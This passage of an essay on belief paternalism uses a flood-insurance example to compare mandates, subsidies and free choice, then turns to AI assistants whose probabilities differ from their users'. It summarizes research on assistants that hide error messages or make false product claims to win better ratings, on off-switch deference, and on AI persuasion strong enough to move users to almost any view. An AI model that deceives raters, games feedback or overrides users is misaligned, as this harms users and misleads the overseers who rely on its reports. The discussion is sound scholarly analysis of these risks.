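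Compared with nobody insuring, the mandate leaves each low-lying owner 11.4 better off and each hillside owner 7.1 worse off, an average gain of about 2.2 per owner. If owners choose for themselves and know the true chances, only the low-lying ones insure, and the average gain is 5.7. Manski and Sheshinski prove that a mandate can never do better than free choice if everyone uses accurate probabilities. It does worse whenever the best option differs among people the planner cannot tell apart.

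Now suppose that everyone misjudges the risk by the same proportion.

| Credence as a multiple of the true chance | Low-lying owners think | Hillside owners think | Who insures | Gain from free choice | Gain from mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% | Low-lying owners | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 3% | Low-lying owners | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 2% | Nobody | 0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 75% | 15% | Everyone | 2.2 | 2.2 |

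If every owner in town believes the chance of a flood is 0.6 times its true value, they are all badly wrong but still make the right choice, and a mandate would leave them 3.5 a head worse off. If they believe it is 0.4 times the true value, nobody insures, and the mandate is better. The low-lying owners stop insuring when their credence falls below about half the true chance, and the hillside owners start when theirs rises above about two and a half times the true chance. Between those thresholds, the mistake doesn't change anyone's choice, so it leaves nobody worse off. A survey could therefore find that people underestimate the chance of a flood by 40% even though they are making no bad choices for a mandate to correct.

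These figures cover only the owners. An insurer charging 12 would lose money if only low-lying owners bought, because their claims would average 18.75, and it would have to raise the price or find the money elsewhere. That can be a reason for compulsory insurance even if nobody is mistaken. To set this problem aside, we could imagine that the owners are instead buying flood barriers, which cost 12 to build and keep all the water out. The sums for the owners would be the same, and no insurer would be involved.

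### The formula for free choice

Manski and Sheshinski calculate average welfare under free choice from the number of people who choose correctly. Let c be the share of a group who pick the option that is really better for them. Then:

Mean welfare under free choice = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population) × [c × value of the better option + (1 − c) × value of the worse option]

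The values use the objective probabilities. Beliefs come in only through c, which is the share of the group whose credences lead them to the same option as the objective probability would. Subtracting welfare under the mandate leaves two terms:

Free choice minus mandate = (share the mandate does not suit) × c × (what the mandate would cost them) − (share it suits) × (1 − c) × (what they lose by choosing otherwise)

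In the town, each share is one half. If all the hillside owners choose correctly, free choice is better as long as 7.1 is more than 11.4 × (1 − c), where c is now the share of low-lying owners who insure. That is true if more than about 38% of them do. (Manski and Sheshinski add up expected utilities, which puts the figure at about 42%. The certainty equivalents used here keep the answers in money and rank the policies in the table the same way.)

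Free choice can be better than a mandate even when many people choose unreliably. Suppose some owners always choose correctly and the rest toss a coin. Free choice is still better if more than about 24% always choose correctly, because the mandate is certain to be wrong for half the town. But Manski and Sheshinski prove that the best mandate is always at least as good as free choice when nobody's choice is related to what is good for them.

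### Doctors and guidelines

Manski and Sheshinski's main example is the clinical guideline, which recommends a treatment for everyone with certain characteristics. They treat guidelines as close to mandates because, although guidelines aren't legally binding, an insurer may refuse to pay for any other treatment, and a doctor who followed the guideline has a defence if a patient sues. The alternative is to let doctors use their own judgement about each patient.

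A woman who may develop breast cancer can have routine checks or closer surveillance, such as more frequent mammograms, which may catch a tumour earlier but expose her to more radiation. One American guideline recommends routine checks if her chance of invasive cancer in the next five years is below 1.7%, and something more aggressive if it is higher. A tool estimates this chance from eight factors, including her age, her biopsies and how many of her mother, sisters and daughters have had the disease.

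The tool does not record how many such relatives she has, or how old any of them were when they fell ill. A woman whose only sister had breast cancer at 35 therefore gives the same answer as a woman with five sisters, one of whom had it at 80. The tool also leaves out more distant relatives and heavy drinking, and it groups Ashkenazi Jewish women, who are thought more likely to carry a dangerous mutation, with all other white women. Her doctor may know all of this, just as the owners know where their houses stand.

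Whether the doctor uses it well is another matter. Manski and Sheshinski give a formula for the threshold at which closer surveillance becomes the better option:

Threshold = (harm of treating someone who would stay well) ÷ (that harm + benefit of treating someone who falls ill)

The same formula gives the 12.4% break-even point for flood insurance. In both cases, a mistaken estimate leads to the wrong choice only if it and the true risk fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The average error in doctors' estimates is therefore a poor guide to how well their patients do.

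Psychologists have compared doctors with statistical formulas since the 1940s, and the formulas have consistently predicted better, even when the doctors had extra information. This is good evidence that doctors forecast badly, but much weaker evidence that patients would do better if doctors followed guidelines instead of using their judgement. Manski and Sheshinski point out that the studies compared predictions of illness, not choices of treatment, and the best treatment also depends on what the patient wants. Most of the studies also tested yes-or-no predictions. A doctor who says "no" shows only that he thinks illness is less likely than not. He might say "no" about every woman he sees and still be able to sort them perfectly into those with a risk above 1.7% and those below it.

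### What the planner has to find out

A planner choosing between a mandate and free choice needs to know what people want, how their true risks vary with things the planner can't observe, and how often they choose correctly. Rough answers will do if they show which policy is better. Manski and Sheshinski doubt that planners often have even rough answers, and they criticise behavioural economists for announcing optimal policies as if planners did.

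A planner can know how well each mandate would work and still not know how well free choice would. Suppose two medicines would each cure half of all patients if everyone took them. If they cure different halves, free choice could cure anywhere from nobody to everybody, depending on how many patients pick the medicine that works for them. A result that Manski proved in 1997 gives the general limits. If each medicine would cure 90%, free choice must cure at least 80%, so it can do at most 10 percentage points worse than a mandate. The planner knows least about free choice when the two cure rates add up to 100%, as in the first example.

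Evidence that people make mistakes doesn't show how much the mistakes harm them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease, and many switched when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost. Manski and Sheshinski note that all the programmes had the same expected result, 200 people alive and 400 dead. Someone who cared only about the expected number of survivors would lose nothing by switching, even if the wording was her only reason.

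A planner who knows that people have become better at choosing still may not know whether to give them more options. In one of the paper's numerical examples, three people choose among three shops along a road and sometimes misjudge which suits them best. If they are very error-prone, the planner should leave only one shop open, and if they are very reliable, all three. Between these extremes, offering all three shops is better than offering a particular pair when people are fairly unreliable, worse when they are more reliable, and better again when they are more reliable still.

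Manski and Sheshinski conclude that planners should stop claiming to optimise and instead use rules designed for people who don't know enough to do so. They list several such rules without applying them to paternalism, but the town example is simple enough to try them on. Suppose the council can't tell whether owners' credences are 0.6 or 0.4 times the true probability.

| | Gain if credences are 0.6 of the truth | Gain if 0.4 | Most it could fall short of the better policy |
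|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Free choice | 5.7 | 0 | 2.2 |

A council that wanted the best worst case would choose the mandate, which guarantees 2.2. One that wanted to minimise its largest possible regret would leave people alone. One that maximised expected welfare would require insurance only if it was more than about 62% sure that the larger mistake was the true one. Because these rules disagree, a council that admits its ignorance must still choose a rule, and must say which one it is using and why.

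### When the planner is wrong

So far we have assumed that the council knows the true flood risk. Suppose instead that it thinks the low-lying houses have a 25% chance of flooding when the true figure is 15%. It expects the mandate to gain the town 2.2 a head. In fact each low-lying owner gains only 2.4 and each hillside owner still loses 7.1, so the town loses about 2.3 a head. Because the mandate covers every house, the council's mistake affects the whole town, whereas an owner's mistake would affect only one house.

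Edward Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, argues that evidence of human error should make us more wary of government decisions, because officials also make mistakes and have less reason to get other people's choices right. If an official misjudges an owner's flood risk, she may lose her savings, but he will probably keep his job. Officials are also easier to influence, since an insurance company that wants to exaggerate the danger might need to persuade only a few councillors instead of thousands of owners. Glaeser is wary of gentler methods too, because voters may find it harder to tell how an official has been steering them than to see a tax or a ban.

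Glaeser's argument is a good reason to distrust a council that keeps its forecasts to itself, but it is weaker against one that publishes them. Companies also mislead customers directly, and a hydrologist with fifty years of records is harder to fool about a river than someone who moved in last month. Since the argument is about incentives, a council could answer part of it by tracking how accurate its forecasts are and letting outsiders check them.

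Sometimes nobody can say whose probabilities are right. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose condemning an arrangement only if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the beliefs of the people involved. A planner can use this test to reject a wasteful bet without deciding who is right, but not to settle a disagreement over whether a house has a 5% or 15% chance of loss, because insuring it is worse than not insuring it at 5% and better at 15%.

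*Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies a planner who combines people's beliefs and tastes but fears that all the beliefs may be wrong. It finds that if she adds up utilities and wants protection against such errors, she will use one person's beliefs for everyone instead of blending them. She can blend beliefs only if people's tastes differ and they share some beliefs. So caution does not give her a neutral probability. Most people in the town would still have their prospects valued with a probability they didn't hold, and would want to know why the planner had chosen someone else's.

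### Informing, subsidising or requiring

In the earlier town, where everyone's credence is 0.4 times the true probability and nobody insures, the mandate gains 2.2 per person. The council could instead inform people, and how much that helps depends on what it tells them.

If the council announces only the town's average, and every owner accepts 15% as the chance for her own house, they will all insure. That gains the same 2.2 as the mandate and makes the same mistake about the hillside, where owners are worse off for believing the announcement even though it is perfectly calibrated. If the council has a map and can announce 25% for the low-lying houses and 5% for the others, the gain rises to 5.7. Owners don't have to believe the announcement entirely, because a low-lying owner who starts at 10% will insure after moving only about a sixth of the way towards 25%.

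A council with such a map could instead require insurance only for low-lying houses, and that would also gain 5.7. Informing people still has the advantage that an owner with a good drain behind her house can take it into account. But the mandate works even when people don't believe the council at all, as in Happyville.

The council can subsidize insurance without the map or anyone's trust. Given their mistaken credences, the low-lying owners would pay up to 9.75 for insurance and the hillside owners only about 2. If the council cuts the price from 12 to 9.5 and funds the cut with a tax of 1.25 on every household, only the low-lying owners insure, and the average gain is 5.7. A tax of 2.5 on going uninsured, with the money returned equally to everyone, would have the same effect. Both policies work without changing anyone's beliefs about the river, because the low-lying owners, though wrong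 about how likely a flood is, are right that it is more likely for them than for people on the hill.

The subsidy also does well if the council has misjudged the town. If credences were 0.6 of the truth, or perfectly accurate, the same people would insure as before and the subsidy would only move money between households. Colin Camerer and his co-authors call policies like this asymmetric paternalism. As quoted by Manski and Sheshinski, they define it by its large benefits to people who make errors and little or no harm to people who don't. The harm here is the 1.25 that a hillside owner pays towards her neighbour's insurance, compared with the 7.1 she would lose under the mandate.

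A subsidy can be too large. If it lowered the price below about 4.9, hillside owners who knew their true risk would insure too, and the result would be the same as under the mandate. A subsidy also does nothing for a low-lying owner who is certain that her house cannot flood, since she won't pay 9.5 for something she thinks is worthless. But by the earlier calculation, the mandate does better only if more than about 62% of low-lying owners refuse the subsidized policy.

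So in this town a mandate is the best choice only if people ignore both the evidence and the price, or if the council can't offer either. That conclusion depends on the owners knowing something useful that the council doesn't. If every house had a 25% chance of flooding and the council knew it, there would be no hillside owners for a mandate to harm. Manski and Sheshinski likewise point out that when everyone has the same preferences, given their true prospects, and the planner knows those preferences, the planner can simply mandate the best option. Objections to that mandate would be about people's right to choose, and a welfare calculation would not answer them.

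### Correcting one belief and distorting another

Informing people carries a risk, because officials who care mainly about the result may be tempted to select what they tell them. Joshi's 2025 argument about spillovers, discussed earlier, is aimed at this risk. It holds that a change that makes one belief more accurate can make others less accurate.

Suppose the river had been quiet for thirty years until a developer paved the fields upstream, and it has flooded twice since. The council fears that hearing about the thirty dry years will make owners complacent, so it leaves those years out of its leaflet. After reading the leaflet, owners on low ground who thought the chance of a flood this year was 10% think it is 25%, which is correct. But they also conclude that the river has always flooded this often, so the paving made no difference. When the developer applies to pave more fields, they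 see no reason to object, even though more paving will make a flood more likely next year.

To avoid this, the council would have had to foresee that its leaflet would influence a planning dispute. The argument doesn't count against publishing the whole record along with the council's estimate. It doesn't count much against the subsidy or the mandate either, because these barely change people's evidence. A council that openly overrules the owners may damage their beliefs less than one that persuades them with only some of the facts.

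### What people do with the power to overrule

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) tested whether people who can overrule others would rather inform them, using two experiments at the University of Cologne. A chooser had to pick between €15 for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of €20 and a 20% chance of nothing. A second person, the choice architect, knew these odds and could either let the choice stand or impose one of the options. The architect had no money at stake.

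In the first experiment, 300 students made this decision for choosers with nine different levels of knowledge. Some choosers would see no results from the lottery before choosing, some would see up to 1,000, and some would learn the exact odds. In the second, 600 architects decided for one chooser who knew nothing about the odds and another who knew them exactly. They overruled the uninformed chooser 22% of the time and the informed one about 8%. In both experiments, full information cut interventions by more than 60%.

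Most architects therefore left even an ignorant chooser alone, and many of those who intervened would have respected the choice if the chooser had known the odds. This is close to Mill's view of the man at the bridge. But when architects knew only that a chooser had an even chance of being informed, 31% intervened, more than when they knew the chooser was ignorant. This result fits Mill's view less well, and Grossmann has no explanation for it.

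The 600 architects could also tell another chooser the odds, and about 80% did, whether or not they could overrule him too. But among the 290 who could do both, the 28 who overruled him were about 30 percentage points less likely to share the odds than those who didn't. Of the 54 who withheld the odds, 13 overruled him, compared with 15 of the 236 who shared them. Grossmann estimates that about 3% of architects withhold information to give themselves a reason to intervene.

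That reading isn't the only explanation for the numbers. Someone who has already decided to impose the €15 has little practical reason to tell the chooser about odds he can't act on, so she might withhold them without any scheme. The reading fits better with a second finding, that architects were about 13 points less likely to share the odds if they thought ignorance would push choosers towards the option the architects preferred. Grossmann describes the analyses behind both results as exploratory.

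The most revealing case for belief paternalism is a chooser who did not know the odds but whose informed preference the architect knew. An architect who wanted only to correct the chooser's beliefs would have imposed what the chooser would have picked had he known the odds. Architects who intervened imposed the safe €15 in 43 of the 54 cases where both they and the chooser preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 12 of the 23 cases where both preferred that. Nearly half of this second, small group therefore imposed an option that neither they nor the chooser preferred. Grossmann suggests that they may have dreaded being responsible if the lottery paid nothing. He estimates that architects across the experiment gave their own preference a weight of roughly a third, though the estimates are imprecise.

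Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, found something similar for patience rather than risk. Their architects decided which combinations of earlier and later payments other people could choose from. They often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead, and believed this helped the choosers. What they removed depended on how they thought they ought to choose themselves. Choosers faced no lottery and were told the payments, so the architects had no false belief to correct and were overruling tastes. As Grossmann describes the results, the architects still left choosers some room to follow their own preferences, and some changed what they imposed after learning how a chooser saw himself.

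Students deciding over €15 in an online experiment differ from officials, who answer to colleagues, rules and voters. Still, both studies found people substituting their own wants when they were supposed to be helping someone else, and an official who says she is only correcting the odds could do the same without noticing. If she publishes the probabilities she used and the wants she attributed to citizens, each owner can work out what they would choose at those probabilities and compare it with what the council has made them buy.

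## AI assistants whose probabilities differ from their users'

Suppose the owner of the river house asks an AI assistant to handle her insurance. She puts the chance of a flood at 5%, and the assistant puts it at 15%. It knows what she wants and has permission to buy a policy for her. Its developers have to decide whose probability it uses.

### Three ways to handle the disagreement

The assistant could follow her 5% and leave the house uninsured, or follow its own 15% and insure. It could also explain why it disagrees, listen to her reply, and then do whatever is best given the probability she ends up with. The table shows the losses under each design, in thousands. In the last column, the owner has taken into account a drain behind the house that the assistant doesn't know about.

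| | The chance is really 15% | The chance is really 5% | She knows about the drain, and the chance is 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use her 5% | 2.4 worse off | Right choice | Right choice |
| Use its own 15% | Right choice | 7.1 worse off | 7.8 worse off |
| Discuss, then follow her revised view | Right if her estimate rises above 12.4% | Right unless it talks her above 12.4% | Right if she mentions the drain and they allow for it |

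Insuring her by mistake costs about three times as much as leaving her uninsured by mistake. So if the true chance is either 15% or 5%, the assistant should insure her only if it is at least 74% sure of the higher figure. If it is 60% sure of 15% and gives the other 40% to her figure of 5%, it should use a probability of 11%, at which she is better off uninsured.

Discussing the disagreement looks like the best design, but it can fail even when the assistant is right. If the owner only partly believes the assistant and settles on 10%, she will still refuse the policy. She may also never mention the drain unless the assistant asks what she knows about the house. Raising every disagreement would be exhausting, but the assistant can safely keep quiet about those that don't affect the decision. For example, if its own estimate is 10%, that is also too low to justify buying the policy.

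Developers' published rules come closest to this design. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to help users without flattery and to raise concerns while respecting the user's final decision. Anthropic's constitution asks its Claude models to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Neither document requires an assistant to pretend that 5% is correct, but both count against secretly buying the policy.

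### Ratings from people who can't see the outcome

Training can push an assistant towards one set of probabilities regardless of its written rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who doesn't know how some advice will turn out has to judge it by her own credences, so a system trained on such ratings learns to give advice that looks good by the raters' credences.

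Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what follows when raters see only part of what a system does. Earlier theory had assumed that they saw everything. In one example, an assistant tries to install software, fails, and can hide the error message. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and leaving the computer untouched is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message and thinks there is a 90% chance that the computer was left untouched values the result at −0.5. If she sees the error, she values it at −5. Hiding the message therefore raises the rating by 4.5, although the installation failed either way.

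Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system makes its results look better than they are. They also describe overjustification, in which a system makes a good impression by doing something that worsens its real results, such as filling the screen with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, a system that earns the best possible ratings but falls short of the best real results must be doing at least one of the two.

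A rating, like the farmer's choice of contract, depends on both what a person believes and what they want, so developers could try to correct for raters' beliefs. If developers knew those beliefs exactly, they could sometimes work out what raters want, but in other cases the ratings would stay ambiguous no matter how many they collected.

An assistant that learns from such ratings has an incentive to change the owner's beliefs, unlike one that simply accepts her 5%. Telling her that the river is perfectly safe would make going uninsured look better to her and might earn a higher rating. Lang and colleagues excluded this possibility by assuming that a system cannot directly influence what the rater observes.

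### Ratings with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied that influence and proposed a remedy. They distinguish the foresight value of a conversation with an assistant, which is the user's expected utility according to her beliefs when the conversation ends, from its hindsight value, which is her expected utility according to an AI model of the world. Moving from foresight to hindsight value replaces her probabilities p with the model's q and keeps her utilities u, as a belief paternalist would.

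Their method simulates what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next, then shows the rater the result before asking for a rating. Because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user about the world, the assistant gains nothing by raising the user's hopes, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant and course advice. In the shopping task, a customer chose among three products with features she couldn't see, most of which the assistant could see. A larger language model simulated the customer, the rater and the world. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product that lacked what the customer needed scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

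When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their real results got worse. In one case, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three televisions were 8K, when none were. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings told her that none were.

Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated the advice out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

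| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people were about equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought, which is why immediate ratings are such a poor guide. The models were small even for 2025, so the figures show how the problem can arise but are weak evidence of how common it is in current products.

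Televisions are also an easier case than floods. A television either has the resolution or it doesn't, whereas the river will probably stay low this year whether the chance of a flood is 5% or 15%. Suppose the chance is 15%, and raters see one simulated year and pick whichever option turned out better. They will favour going uninsured 85% of the time, and the assistant will learn to advise against a policy that is better for the owner on average. Showing raters a hundred simulated years, fifteen of them with floods, would avoid this.

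Even with hindsight training, the advice that raters reward depends on the simulation's probabilities. If the simulated river floods 40% of the time and the real one floods far less often, raters will reward an assistant for selling insurance to people who don't need it. Hindsight training removes the incentive to mislead users but doesn't make the simulation's forecasts accurate.

### When a machine gains by asking

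A system may also be unsure what the user wants, which gives it a reason to let her decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person switch it off if she objects. The robot aims to do what is best for her but doesn't know exactly what that is.

Suppose an assistant can order a flood barrier that would block the owner's view. If she cares little about the view, the barrier is worth 6 to her, and if she cares a lot, it leaves her 4 worse off. The assistant thinks the two cases are equally likely. Ordering the barrier without asking is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, and she answers in her own interests, she will accept only when the barrier is worth 6 to her, so asking is worth 0.5 × 6 =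 3 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always chooses what is best for her. It does strictly better if it thinks the action it is considering could turn out either good or bad for her. The robot doesn't need any special respect for human authority, because her choice is evidence about whether the action is good for her.

If the owner underestimates the chance of a flood, she might refuse a barrier that would be good for her. The table shows how this weakens the reason to ask her.

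| The assistant's credence that she cares little about the view | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking if she never refuses wrongly | Asking is better if she wrongly refuses less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 67% of the time |
| 90% | 5 | 5.4 | 7% of the time |

The percentages in the last column apply to cases in which the barrier would be good for her. An assistant that is already fairly sure what she wants has little to learn by asking, so even a small risk of a misinformed refusal can outweigh it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for cases in which the robot's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve:

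Incentive to defer = (variance of the estimate × how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's real value) − (size of the average estimate × chance that she overrules the robot)

Misinformation weakens the link between her approval and the real value, which shrinks the first term. *The Off-Switch Game* gives a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone unfit to hold the off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

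A belief paternalist takes the person's wants as known, so the main reason for deferring in this model seems not to apply to him. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knew someone's utilities exactly could still need an off switch, because she might know a fact that it doesn't. The owner's drain is such a fact. An assistant that attributes every refusal to the owner's ignorance about floods will miss both the drain and any signs that it has misunderstood what she wants.

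### When the machine has the wrong model

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers what a person wants from her orders and then does what it calculates is best. They prove that the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it does better if she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own goals, though it must sometimes disobey her to gain this advantage.

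The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out things the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations disobeyed too rarely, but still did better than the obedient one.

The owner's assistant would make the same error if its model included only her savings and left out her plan to live cheaply with her sister after a flood. It would attribute her refusal of insurance to a mistaken belief about the chance of a flood.

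Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first few orders while checking whether its model would have led it to recommend them too. Under the method of inference they favour, a sound model's recommendations should nearly always match a person's first order, so frequent mismatches are a sign that the model is missing something and the robot should keep obeying. An assistant could run a similar test on small decisions first. For example, if its model can't account for its owner's choice of broadband contract, it probably shouldn't overrule her on flood insurance.

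### Whose forecasts are better?

The case for using an assistant's probabilities is stronger the more accurate they are. The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasts is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs on questions nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI explains that some questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated automatically from databases of information such as share prices and economic statistics. The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction.

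*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 language models had overtaken the median member of the public but not superforecasters, who had a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the gap had probably closed. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that they may change as more questions resolve.

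Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that earlier in 2026 superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in the summer that the very best people were still slightly ahead and would stay ahead for about another six months.

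Most users are not superforecasters, so an assistant with one of the best systems probably forecasts public events better than its user. That is some reason to prefer its 15% to the owner's 5%, but its record on elections and share prices is at best indirect evidence of how well it can estimate the risk of a flood in her cellar. On the test's market questions, forecasters can see the market price, which already combines many people's information. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse on these questions than the price they had been given, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters. No market sets a price on a flood at the owner's house, and she is the one who knows about the drain.

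### Winning the argument

An assistant that discusses the disagreement with its owner, and then acts only on the view she ends up with, seems to respect her beliefs, but a persuasive enough assistant could talk her into almost any view.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation in which an AI system or a person tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

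In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI systems can supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to replies of human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when the other side was making things up.

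That is a serious problem for an assistant that defers to its user's revised view. Suppose 100 owners each have a credence of 5% and use an assistant that estimates 15%. The assistant is right about 80 of their houses, and the owners are right about the other 20.

| What the assistant does | Average gain per owner, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Follows each owner's 5% | 0 |
| Follows its own 15% | 0.5 |
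| Discusses it, and persuades 75% of owners when right and 25% when wrong | 1.1 |
| Discusses it, and persuades 75% of owners either way | 0.4 |

Owners do best with discussion if they are harder to persuade when the assistant is wrong, perhaps because they know about their drains. If it persuades them as often when it is wrong as when it is right, they would do slightly better on average if it acted on its own estimate. After a discussion, they would at least have agreed to the purchase, which matters to anyone who cares about their authority over their own affairs, but their agreement would not be evidence that the assistant was right.

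The experiments tested opinions on policy rather than probabilities, and the systems had instructions to persuade. An assistant with instructions to explain both sides might shift people less. The shift had also shrunk from about 13 points to about 2 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later. But an owner who bought a year's insurance on the day of the conversation would have acted before the effect faded.

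Short answers would help, though an assistant could still be as persuasive as a champion debater. The assistant could also ask for the owner's reasons before giving its own figure, so that they discuss the drain before the thirty-seven claims.

### Acting for the user or for the designer

Developers choose an assistant's design for everyone who uses it, not only for the single owner considered so far. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether a machine should act as a proxy for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many machines. She shows that the answer matters whenever there is risk.

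In one of Thoma's cases, a machine that coordinates rescues can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks that is reasonable. But the machine's designer is settling many such choices at once. Across 100 of them, always taking the chance saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and is less than 0.5% likely to save fewer than 100. From the designer's point of view, choosing the certain rescue every time looks like a mistake.

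The same reasoning applies to flood insurance even if everyone accepts the 15%. Uninsured owners would have 88,750 on average, and insured owners 88,000, so a million owners would save 750 million by going without insurance. But an owner who loses 75,000 can't draw on her neighbours' savings, so a designer who cares about owners' welfare has to consider how much the money is worth to each of them.

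Whether the designer should want the owner insured depends on why her utility is the square root of her wealth. If each extra thousand matters less to her the richer she is, insurance produces more total welfare, and the designer should want her to have it. If every thousand matters equally and she just dislikes gambling, Thoma's argument gives the designer a reason to set that dislike aside and leave her uninsured. A designer concerned with total welfare has to consider this difference, which a belief paternalist acting for one owner can ignore.

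Thoma sees advantages in both answers. Machines that act for their users leave room for reasonable disagreement, while machines that act for designers can produce better results overall. She adds that imposing a setting on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately that person's to make. Whether to insure a house is normally the owner's business alone, whereas how a self-driving car treats pedestrians also concerns other people, so the case for acting as the user's proxy is stronger for insurance decisions.

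However, the example of the client and her lawyer showed that acting for someone doesn't settle whose probability to use. Thoma assumes that the machine already has precise probabilities, but her discussion of responsibility also applies to disputes about them. If the developer fixes the probability at 15% and the owner can't change it, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a bad purchase. Developers could instead let her enter her own figure, as some philosophers propose for the ethical settings of self-driving cars, and have the assistant tell her when its own figure would lead to a different decision.

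### One mistake, a million users

People who estimate their own flood risk make different mistakes. Suppose a million houses each have a 5% chance of flooding, and a tenth of the owners overestimate it and insure. They lose 7,100 each, or 710 million in total. If all the owners instead leave the decision to one assistant, which has a 10% chance of wrongly putting every house's risk at 15%, the expected loss is still 710 million, but the actual loss will be either nothing or 7.1 billion.

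Each owner faces the same 10% chance of a bad purchase as before, so she has no new reason to complain for herself, but other people might. If the assistant underestimated the danger instead, a whole valley could be uninsured when the river rose, and a relief fund that could help a few families might run out of money. But a shared mistake is easier to find and fix. A developer with records from a million houses could notice that floods were three times as common as predicted and correct the estimate for everyone, whereas nobody can correct a million owners' separate estimates.

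A shared forecast can also stop people learning from each other. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who each receive a private hint from an information system, see earlier people's choices, and then make their own. Suppose earlier choices imply an 80% probability that the valley is safe, and the next owner receives a hint of danger that is right 70% of the time. Her credence that the valley is safe falls only to about 63%, so she acts as though it is safe, like everyone before her. Because her hint doesn't change her choice, nobody after her learns of it, and the same will happen to their hints.

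A system designed to help its users could break this pattern by making its hints more accurate, while one designed to steer everyone towards a particular choice would sometimes do better by making them vaguer. Arghal and colleagues find that such a system can substantially raise or lower people's welfare even if its hints are truthful, it has no more information than its users and everyone can see how reliable the hints are. An owner who compares her assistant's advice with her neighbours' choices may be relying on the same forecast twice, since it may also have shaped those choices.

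Users' objections are useful to a developer for the same reason. If thousands of owners told their assistants about their drains, the developer could check whether houses with drains flooded less often and improve everyone's estimates. An assistant that bought the policies without asking would not collect that evidence.
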